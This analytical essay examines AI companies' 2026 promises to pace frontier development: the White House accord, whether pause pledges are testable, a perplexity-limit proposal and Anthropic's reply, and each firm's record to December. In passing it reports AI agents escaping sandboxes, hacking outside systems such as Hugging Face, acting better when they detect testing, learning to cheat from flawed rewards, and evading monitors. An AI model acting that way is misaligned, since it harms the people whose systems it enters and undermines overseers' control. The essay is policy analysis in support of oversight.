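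The Defense Production Act of 1950 might allow rivals to agree to a slowdown without a new law. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and gives companies that follow the agreed plan a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate suppliers of medical equipment during the Covid-19 pandemic. To use it for a slowdown, a president would have to consider unchecked AI progress a threat to national defence, but Trump sees slower progress as the threat.

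### The White House accord

On 29 September, eleven days after the lawsuit, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Zuckerberg for Meta, Huang for Nvidia and Musk for his AI company. All four defendants signed, as did the two firms whose leaders had most openly rejected an industry-wide slowdown. Microsoft did not sign.

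The commitments fit on a single page. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control and audit:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including dangers from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. It also ensures that its models do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways.
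2. **An internal checking team.** These staff make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. **An outside auditor.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. **A committee of the board.** Independent directors receive reports from all of these people and see that the company deals with the problems.

The agreement covers training as well as deployment, which is a strength given what happened at Hugging Face. It also includes a promise to prevent hacking, and at least half the signatories had already had incidents of that kind. Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

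The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but said the companies should police themselves. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no mention of a penalty for a company that violates the accord. Companies appear free to choose their own auditors and keep the findings private. Karpf's doubts about the independence of embedded evaluators apply to these auditors too.

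None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models, which helps explain why Zuckerberg and Huang could sign. Mascellino's detailed account also mentions no cap on computing power, no waiting period before a model can help build its successor and no agreed level of capability. If an auditor finds that a model has learned to escape from its sandbox, the company should fix the problem, but the layers don't require it to stop training in the meantime.

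| What Amodei called for on 12 September | What the accord provides |
|---|---|
| Evaluators working permanently inside every frontier company | Outside audits, with no permanent presence required |
| Common safety standards | Regular meetings to develop them |
| Limits on the rate of progress | Nothing |
| Government help with coordination | A presidential invitation, but no antitrust waiver |
| Agreements with authoritarian countries | Nothing |

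David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to Trump's leadership, while Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", Basu reported. Sacks is right that the signatories accepted some responsibility, since outside audits and board oversight go further than Huang's advice at Dreamforce. But on 12 September Sacks had dared Anthropic and OpenAI to agree not to build superintelligence, and they didn't agree to that in the accord. Amodei's description is better, because the accord gives all six companies a basis for checking safeguards but leaves out the slowdown that he and Altman had endorsed. Calling it a start does assume that something will follow, though, and the signatories accepted only that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations.

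A White House ceremony does not protect the companies from antitrust law either. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected the argument that oil companies could escape a price-fixing charge because officials had known about their programme and tacitly approved it. The meetings on safety standards should carry fairly little legal risk if they keep to technical questions. The risk would grow if executives started comparing the dates of their next training runs.

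### What Congress could change

The narrow antitrust waiver that Amodei wanted would allow a slowdown without requiring one, but its chances in Congress looked poor in September. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption, because they could use it to collude and stifle competition. Huamani reported that several Democrats wanted sweeping action on AI, while Republicans largely followed Trump.

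Hawley objects to private coordination, but not to regulation. In September 2025 he and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would bar developers from deploying their most advanced systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme. The bill might delay some releases, but it would neither permit rivals to coordinate nor limit how fast they trained new models. The bill that Bernie Sanders announced after Coxon's resignation would require the companies to stop.

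A mandatory slowdown would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because a company that slows down to obey a statute has not made a deal with its rivals. The same is true of the law Amodei outlined in November. Such a law would be legally simpler than a voluntary agreement, but it would require far more from Congress than the waiver Hawley had already ruled out.

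## Can anyone tell when the stated conditions are met?

Congress has passed neither an antitrust waiver nor a limit on the pace of AI development, so for now a slowdown depends mostly on what the companies' leaders have promised. Many of their promises are untestable, because nothing an outsider could observe would show that the speaker had broken them. This is a more exact criticism than the common one that the promises are vague.

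Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher on online learning, came close to this criticism when he commented on OpenAI's November proposal for "evolving limits" on superintelligence. He thought it was a fancy "way of saying there are no limits".

### Four faults

A conditional promise has the form "if *C* happens, we will do *A*". The speaker breaks it only if *C* happens and *A* doesn't follow, so an outsider has to be able to tell whether each of them has happened. Four faults can get in the way:

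- **The trigger is undefined.** Lehane promised that OpenAI would slow or stop work that posed an "unacceptable" risk. Two honest people could read the same test results and disagree about whether that had happened.
- **The speaker is the judge.** Amodei promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Only Anthropic's leaders know what they believe.
- **Only others can fulfil the condition.** Hassabis would support a pause if the whole world agreed to one. While any important country refuses, nothing that Google does can break his word.
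- **The action has no measure or deadline.** Altman said that progress should be slower than it could be, but not by how much or from when.

Unlike the other faults, the third leaves Hassabis's statement testable in principle, because everyone would notice if the whole world agreed to pause and Google carried on.

A leader can be sincere about an untestable promise and may well keep it, but rivals can't rely on it.

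### Eight statements, part by part

The table scores eight examples on the six parts of a conditional statement. "Clear" means an outsider could apply the speaker's words, "vague" means the speaker addressed the part but left room for dispute, and "missing" means the speaker didn't address it. The scores are rough, and some could reasonably be one step higher or lower.

| Statement | Trigger | Action | Scope | Who else must join | Who judges | What ends it |
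|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic, November 2026: "we would stop" | Vague | Clear | Vague | Clear: nobody | The company | Missing |
| Altman, OpenAI, September 2026: "slower than it otherwise could be" | Missing | Vague | Vague | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Lehane, OpenAI, September 2026: slow or stop if a risk is "unacceptable" | Vague | Vague | Clear | Clear: nobody | The company | Vague |
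| Hassabis, Google DeepMind, January 2026: "I think so" | Vague | Vague | Vague | Vague: "the whole world" | Missing | Vague |
| Musk, SpaceXAI, September 2026: "Dario is right" | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Microsoft's framework, February 2026: "pause development and deployment" | Vague | Clear | Clear | Clear: nobody | The company | Vague |
| Zuckerberg, Meta, September 2026: "take the time that you need" | Vague | Vague | Vague | Clear: nobody | The company | Vague |
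| Huang, Nvidia, September 2026: pause an unsafe product and fix it | Vague | Clear | Clear | Clear: nobody | The company | Vague |

None of the eight statements has a clear trigger or a clear end for the pause, and none gives the decision to an outsider. Speakers most often leave out who would decide and when the pause would end, each of which is missing from three statements.

Leaders are clearest about who else would have to join a pause. Five of the eight statements don't require anyone else to act, so the common complaint that AI companies use each other as an excuse not to act applies less to this group than one might expect. However, each company that made one of these five promises decides for itself whether it has to do anything.

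The comparison is a little unfair to Musk and Hassabis, because people don't usually set out detailed conditions in a three-word post or an answer on stage. Microsoft's framework does best partly because it is a written policy. Lehane could also point to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which describes levels of danger in more detail than a blog post can. But all of them could have added the missing details later, and Musk and Hassabis had both said for years that the question was urgent.

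### "Slower than it otherwise could be"

To check Altman's statement, an outsider would need to know how fast OpenAI would have progressed without its safety work. Suppose its best model gains eight points on some scale of ability in six months. Altman has kept his word only if the model would have gained more without that work, say ten points, and an outsider can't tell that from the eight-point gain.

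One could try to use the past trend as the "otherwise". Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a suitable scale, which uses a statistical method from educational testing to place models and benchmarks together, so that a model gets a score even if it has taken only some of the tests. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two years before, with the change coming in April 2024.

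That change is also the problem with using a trend. Anyone who extended the line from before April 2024 would have concluded that the industry was racing, even if every company had been holding back a little. By 2026 AI was speeding up AI research, so OpenAI could be well above its old trend and still be moving more slowly than it could have. It could also fall below the trend because its researchers had run out of ideas. Even OpenAI's managers can only estimate what the company would have done otherwise, though they can count the days that a model waited for a safety review.

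A promise to let in evaluators is much easier to check. According to Huamani, Amodei proposed in September that the outside teams have offices, access badges and company laptops. If a company promised six evaluators badges by 1 November, anyone could ask those evaluators on 2 November whether they had their badges.

Amodei gave no date, but he wrote that Anthropic was committing to this step "now", so readers could fairly have called the commitment unmet if nobody from METR had started by the end of the year. Thirty-three days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six members, with company equipment and workspace.

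Even this promise is only partly checkable. A badge is easy to verify, but "employee-like" access is not, because employees differ in what they may see. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what information such evaluators should get or how they should report their findings. A company can also admit any number of evaluators without slowing development, and the leaders have so far been most precise about the steps that slow them down least.

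The main exception is Anthropic's delay of its next large training run. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei giving the delay's length, "at least six weeks", and its months, November to January. Outsiders can't see a training run that hasn't started, but METR's staff might be able to confirm the dates.

### A number for the limit

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Jakub Pachocki tried to supply the missing measure. He argued that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, and use it in shared safety standards.

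A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ be the probabilities it gave to the *n* tokens that actually came. Then:

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

perplexity = *e* raised to the power of the log-perplexity

Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The logarithms are about −0.69, −1.39, −0.69 and −1.39, so the log-perplexity is 1.04 and the perplexity is 2.83. On average, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 2.83 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Researchers also call the log-perplexity cross-entropy loss, or loss, and lower is better.

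overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures that Pachocki gave. The last two columns follow from them if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
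| The range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the exchange by 机器之心, lists several reasons Pachocki had for choosing this measure. A single number covers a wide range of abilities. It doesn't saturate, as ordinary benchmarks do once models answer every question correctly. It may give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. A company can also measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and before the reinforcement learning that may make the model dangerous.

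*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) describes a proposal for "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

This has a clearer end than any of the eight statements in the table, and it would have a clear trigger if somebody chose the number. Pachocki did not say that the first limit should be 0.70, but a limit at that level would matter soon. 机器之心 reports 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased OpenAI model from November, so another drop of about the same size would reach 0.70.

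#### Comparing one company with another

A shared limit has to mean the same thing at each company, but raw perplexity depends on how a company splits text into tokens. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a sentence equally well, each giving it a total log probability of −12. The company that splits the sentence into 15 tokens reports a loss of 0.80 per token, and the company that splits it into 20 reports 0.60.

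Dividing by the number of characters would fix this, and OpenAI staff quickly replied that an adjustment was easy. An outside body would also have to give every company the same text, one that none of them had trained on. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, an assessment for the AI Futures Project, think a reasonable third party could do this fairly easily, but note that Pachocki didn't name anyone to judge whether companies were keeping to the limit.

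### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic answered on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called Pachocki's article "a valuable contribution" and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. 机器之心 gives the figures:

| Anthropic model | Date | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
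| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Strongest internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Anthropic's reported loss is far lower than OpenAI's, but that doesn't mean Anthropic is ahead. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. Both curves have fallen steeply in 2026. If the companies keep publishing them, outsiders will at least be able to see whether each company is speeding up or slowing down, which they could not do in September, when Altman and Amodei endorsed pacing.

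Kaplan thought that loss was an excellent research tool but had three drawbacks as a limit.

#### It misses what happens after pretraining

Loss doesn't measure anything that a model learns from reinforcement learning. Kaplan showed this with OpenAI's own models, which he scored on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
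| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's data have the same pattern. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity over time. Their ECI scores rose about 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores did, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on loss would at most roughly halve the speed of progress, which is still a far greater slowdown than any leader has promised.

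Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity doesn't account for advances outside pretraining, and he wanted limits based on "other measurements" too. So the two scientists disagree less than the headlines suggested.

#### It is easy to game

If a limit forbids a loss below 0.75, a company whose model would break it can make the model look worse. Kaplan noted that it could, for instance, change how the learning rate falls at the end of training or give the model an additional objective. The reported loss might rise from 0.74 to 0.76 while the finished product stayed just as good. This would cost the company almost nothing, because customers don't pay for low loss. To get a lower score on a broad test of ability, though, the company would have to sell a worse product or lie.

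In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never uses the letter Z could be extremely capable but would have infinite perplexity on any text with a Z in it, because it gives that letter a probability of zero. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues still think perplexity is harder to game than a safety case, which doesn't depend on a concrete metric.

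Perplexity can also be misleading when nobody is cheating. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the measure does not always favour the more accurate model, because it also rewards confidence. For example, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 51% on each of ten yes-or-no questions would get all ten right and have a perplexity of 1.96. A model that gives the right answer 99% on nine of them and 40% on the tenth would get one wrong but have a better (lower) perplexity of 1.11.

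#### It could push companies towards riskier training

Kaplan's third objection is that companies unable to improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports that the company has evidence linking flawed environments to some recent incidents.

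He also compared four Claude models that had gone through the later stages of training together. The larger the pretrained model, the less misbehaviour Anthropic's automated audit found, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is thin evidence, as Kaplan admitted, because Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising that it was being tested and may have behaved better for that reason.

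There is also a risk that supports Pachocki's side of the argument. OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan replied that the models doing the monitoring improve too. Neither man has shown which effect is larger, though the case for limiting pretraining depends heavily on it.

#### What Kaplan would measure instead

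Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also measure how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A few days earlier, Mowshowitz had complained in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that Anthropic preferred tests of capability but had failed to name a concrete metric. Kaplan has now named several, but in 凤凰网科技's account none of them comes with a threshold, so it is no easier to tell whether his plan has been broken than whether Pachocki's has.

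A score for the finished model is more accurate than loss, but it is available only after reinforcement learning. That may be too late, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Loss is available earlier but misses a lot. A company could reasonably use loss to decide when evaluators should start looking closely, and the broader score to decide whether training may continue.

### In defence of vague promises

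Leaders have good reasons not to name a number. They may not know the right one, and setting a precise limit makes it more likely that people will try to get around it.

The perplexity figures support the first reason. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in response to OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted "which capabilities would fall where" on it. Pachocki admitted that he didn't know what abilities would appear between 0.68 and 0.70. A company that had promised in 2023 to stop at some level of loss would have been guessing what its models could do at that level.

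California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a frontier model by a precise threshold of 10²⁶ calculations in training, 机器之心 reports. In December Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer. Better algorithms had made the threshold obsolete within a few years, without anyone having to evade it. Anthropic has asked since June for a threshold of 10²⁵.

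A vague promise can also cover a danger that nobody foresaw. Zuckerberg's open-ended rule could have covered agents leaving each other messages on a software package server, which no list of triggers from early 2026 would have included.

These are good reasons to leave a trigger open, but they don't explain why so few statements name an outside judge, a minimum length for the pause or a condition for resuming. A leader can settle all three without knowing where the danger begins. Someone who can't define "unacceptable" could still promise to let METR decide and to publish its answer within a month. A company could also combine a precise minimum trigger with a general clause for surprises, as many contracts do.

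The argument that a limit would be gamed is weaker when a leader makes it about his own company. Altman doesn't need to be protected from OpenAI evading a limit he set himself. The worry makes more sense for a limit that rivals share, where the usual remedy is an auditor who can change the test. Larsen and colleagues support a perplexity limit for roughly this reason. They expect people to notice the worst tricks and improve the standard over time.

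### Who keeps score

Several outside groups grade AI companies, but mostly on promises other than those about pausing development. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and other researchers scored 16 companies on the eight voluntary commitments they had made to the White House from 2023 onwards. Their detailed rubric gave points only for publicly disclosed behaviour. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero.

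A company can score zero on that rubric because it did nothing or because it did something without disclosing it, which is a real possibility with security. The method works best for promises to publish things.

The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, has a panel of experts grade companies in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, the panel graded eight companies on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+. No company scored above a D on existential safety, which includes having a credible plan for controlling superintelligence. The institute campaigns for a slowdown, so companies can question its choice of indicators, but it publishes them for anyone to check.

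Neither project can show whether a company has kept a promise to pause. That would require recording when each trigger occurred and whether the company then stopped, but none of the eight statements above has a trigger clear enough to record.

Evaluators inside a company can see much more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which is what Amodei's proposed speed limit is meant to control. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster.

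METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had used this power, and it listed the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. So readers know roughly what is missing, but they can't check how METR weighed it. This is still clearly better than relying on Anthropic's word, because METR doesn't sell AI models.

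## What the companies did after September 2026

People outside an AI company can still see when it releases a model, how well the model scores, what the company says it has delayed and roughly how much it plans to spend. In the twelve weeks after Amodei's first essay, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released stronger models. Anthropic also postponed training its next model.

### What would count as slowing down

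| Sign | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Longer gaps between models | Customers get new capabilities later | The company may be using stronger models internally, or may just be late |
| Smaller gains per model | Capabilities are improving less | A test shows no gains once models score close to 100% |
| Less computing power for training | The company is doing less of one kind of work | Better methods can make a stronger model with less computing |
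| Releases held back for testing | The company is giving up revenue | Training may continue as before |
| Costly safety work | People and money have moved away from improving capabilities | Spending on capabilities may be growing even faster |

A late release does not necessarily mean that a company is holding back. Gemini 3.5 Pro, for example, was already months late in August, but there was no sign that Google had delayed it as an act of restraint.

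A company can speed up while holding its computing power steady, even though computing power looks like a more objective measure. METR spent eleven weeks between August and October studying how fast Anthropic was improving its models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers found the pace had roughly doubled and were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this.

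All these signs also lag behind companies' decisions, because a frontier model takes months to train and test. The models released in October and November mostly reflect choices made before 12 September. If a company slowed down the day after Amodei's essay, outsiders might see little evidence of it until 2027, unless the company announced what it had postponed.

### The record from September to December

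| Date in 2026 | Company | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| September | OpenAI | Paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from its sandbox |
| 14 September | Microsoft | Published a draft code of conduct, which it did not yet use in training |
| 18 September | Anthropic | Took on Accenture, a consulting firm, as an evaluator |
| 29 September | OpenAI | Presented new agent products at its DevDay conference |
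| 29 September | SpaceXAI and five others | Signed the White House accord, which does not limit pace |
| 12 October | Meta | Released Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full |
| 15 October | Anthropic | Announced that METR staff had begun to get employee-like access |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 |
| November | OpenAI | Had GPT-6.2 Astra in public use |
| 16 November | OpenAI | Announced a pilot with four outside assessors |
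| 19 November | Anthropic | Began trading on the stock market |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Announced that it had postponed its next big training run, along with other voluntary steps |
| Early December | Google | Had Gemini 4 in public use |

SpaceXAI and Microsoft are the hardest to judge. Neither appears to have taken in embedded evaluators or announced that it was delaying a model.

#### Gaps between releases

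Meta's pace is the easiest to compare with the months before. Meta published *Introducing Muse Spark* on 8 April, *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* on 9 July and *Muse Wonder* (2026) on 12 October. The gaps are 92 and 95 days, so the pace hardly changed, as one would expect since Zuckerberg had refused to join a slowdown.

OpenAI and Anthropic had called for pacing, but their releases don't look obviously slower. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and its successor less than three months later. Anthropic's Fable 5 was out by June. Fable 5.1 was out by 12 September, when Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, mentioned using it to write about Amodei's essay. Fable 5.2 followed 58 days later.

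#### Gains in capability

The new models were also much better at some kinds of work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic reported scores of about 21% for GPT-6 Astra, which came about ten months later, and 41.3% for Fable 5.2, which came two months after that. These models come from different companies, so the comparison exaggerates how fast either company was improving, but it shows no clear slowdown.

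Another test, ARC-AGI-3, measures reasoning in unfamiliar environments. Frontier models scored under 1% when ARC Prize launched it in March. By November, according to posts by Mowshowitz, Fable 5.2 had scored 79% and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% on the standard setup. Because this gain covers eight months, it is weak evidence of what changed in September.

Unreleased models were improving too. According to figures Kaplan published in December, Anthropic's pretraining loss fell by 0.029 in the 22 months to April 2026 and by another 0.025 in the seven months to November. The November figure is for an internal model stronger than Fable 5.2. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They withheld their methods, which was responsible, but the discoveries also show how much a company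 can advance between releases.

### Outside evaluators

Anthropic moved quickly on independent evaluation, the step it had promised to take alone. It and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up such evaluation. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has some interest in favourable results. By mid-October, Anthropic was also working with the evaluator SecureBio and was in early talks with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, warned that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reported.

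METR has already disagreed with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review on 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, when the company had strong reason to want good news. METR had started work in August, before Amodei's September promise, so the promise deserves only part of the credit for the review.

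Altman had promised similar access on 12 September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed 65 days later and named four partners:

- **Apollo Research** is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- **METR** is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date.
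- **Transluce** is spending six weeks on site to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, as described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- **Goodfire** is studying what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make them safer.

These projects are useful, and no law required OpenAI to start them, but they are narrower than what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access he had offered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but thought OpenAI was backing away from the promise. He noted that the company linked the pilot to its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He also thought Goodfire's part looked a lot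 like contract work.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information before publishing, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo has less freedom to publish what employees say. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that a manager had skipped a safety check to meet a deadline, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal.

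That restriction matters particularly at OpenAI, where, before the July attack, executives reportedly set aside two employees' warnings about monitoring. An assessor who heard such a warning today might have to leave it out.

OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in August. If METR is now examining that run, the run has since gone ahead.

### What Anthropic postponed

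Anthropic made three separate delays, which news reports sometimes ran together:

1. **Training.** It moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.
2. **Release.** It paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests.
3. **Internal use.** It limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

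*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei on the last two but treats the six weeks as a delay to a finished model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) explains that the six weeks apply to a model Anthropic has not yet trained, and that the company's existing models stay available. Amodei described the release pause as recent and did not name the models involved. Anthropic had introduced Fable 5.2 only three weeks before.

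Anthropic's training delay is the best evidence of pacing from any company in this period. It did not depend on rivals, and it began before the model existed, so it would have covered an accident during testing like the one in July. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress on safety and security was not good enough by January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

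#### How much is six weeks?

Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay of that length would use up about half of a three-month lead over a rival.

The delay looks smaller next to METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had doubled compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Even if the delay had stopped all of Anthropic's progress for six weeks out of 26, which is more than it did, the company would still have made 40 weeks of progress at the old rate by working twice as fast for the other 20 weeks.

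METR's estimate is very uncertain, though. Lorica reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

| Speed compared with the old pace | Progress in 26 weeks with a six-week stop, in weeks at the old pace |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 22 |
| 1.4 times | 28 |
| 2 times | 40 |
| 2.9 times | 58 |

Anthropic would fall below its 2025 pace only if the true speed-up were less than 1.3 times. So the delay probably made the company slower than it would otherwise have been, but still faster than it was in 2025. Amodei had never claimed more than that, and wrote in September that progress would "still seem fast".

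#### People and security

The staff changes may matter more than the six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Most of those already moved came from the teams that make models more capable.

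A company loses valuable labor when it moves some of its best researchers off the work its customers pay for. But METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic to help from AI, so the remaining researchers might be able to replace some of that labor with more agents.

Parekh reports that Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, using its models to find many of them. The company put its most sensitive models on restricted computing clusters. These measures could help protect the American lead, but they don't themselves slow development. The number of issues is a poor measure of effort, because one serious flaw can matter more than thousands of minor ones.

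#### Did the delay cost Anthropic anything?

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to Ortutay. One day's price isn't enough to show why. The rise could mean that investors don't punish restraint, which would give chief executives less reason to fear it. But investors may also have been excited by rumours that weekend, mentioned by Nolan, of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption.

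Anthropic was also under pressure from safety advocates. More than 100 protesters gathered at its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. The company may have hoped to answer these critics by moving researchers, but the researchers it moved did stop working on capabilities.

### Money and computing power

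OpenAI postponed selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", as Altman put it (quoted in Basu). Staying private could help, because public shareholders may object to a costly delay. But OpenAI was seeking money at the time from private investors, who will also want a return. Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest public share offering on record and announced its training delay eleven days later, so a company does not have to be private to show restraint.

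According to Basu, the products OpenAI presented at DevDay were meant to make AI more persistent, capable and independent. They included a personal assistant to rival Meta's Muse. A company can sell such products while slowing training, and Amodei has argued that customers could get much more out of the models they already have. But popular agents also help fund the next model and give rivals a reason to respond.

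OpenAI also kept its aim of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November, estimated that OpenAI's agents could complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Pursuing automated AI research is the part of OpenAI's record least consistent with a slowdown, because Amodei and Pachocki both worry most about AI that speeds up AI research.

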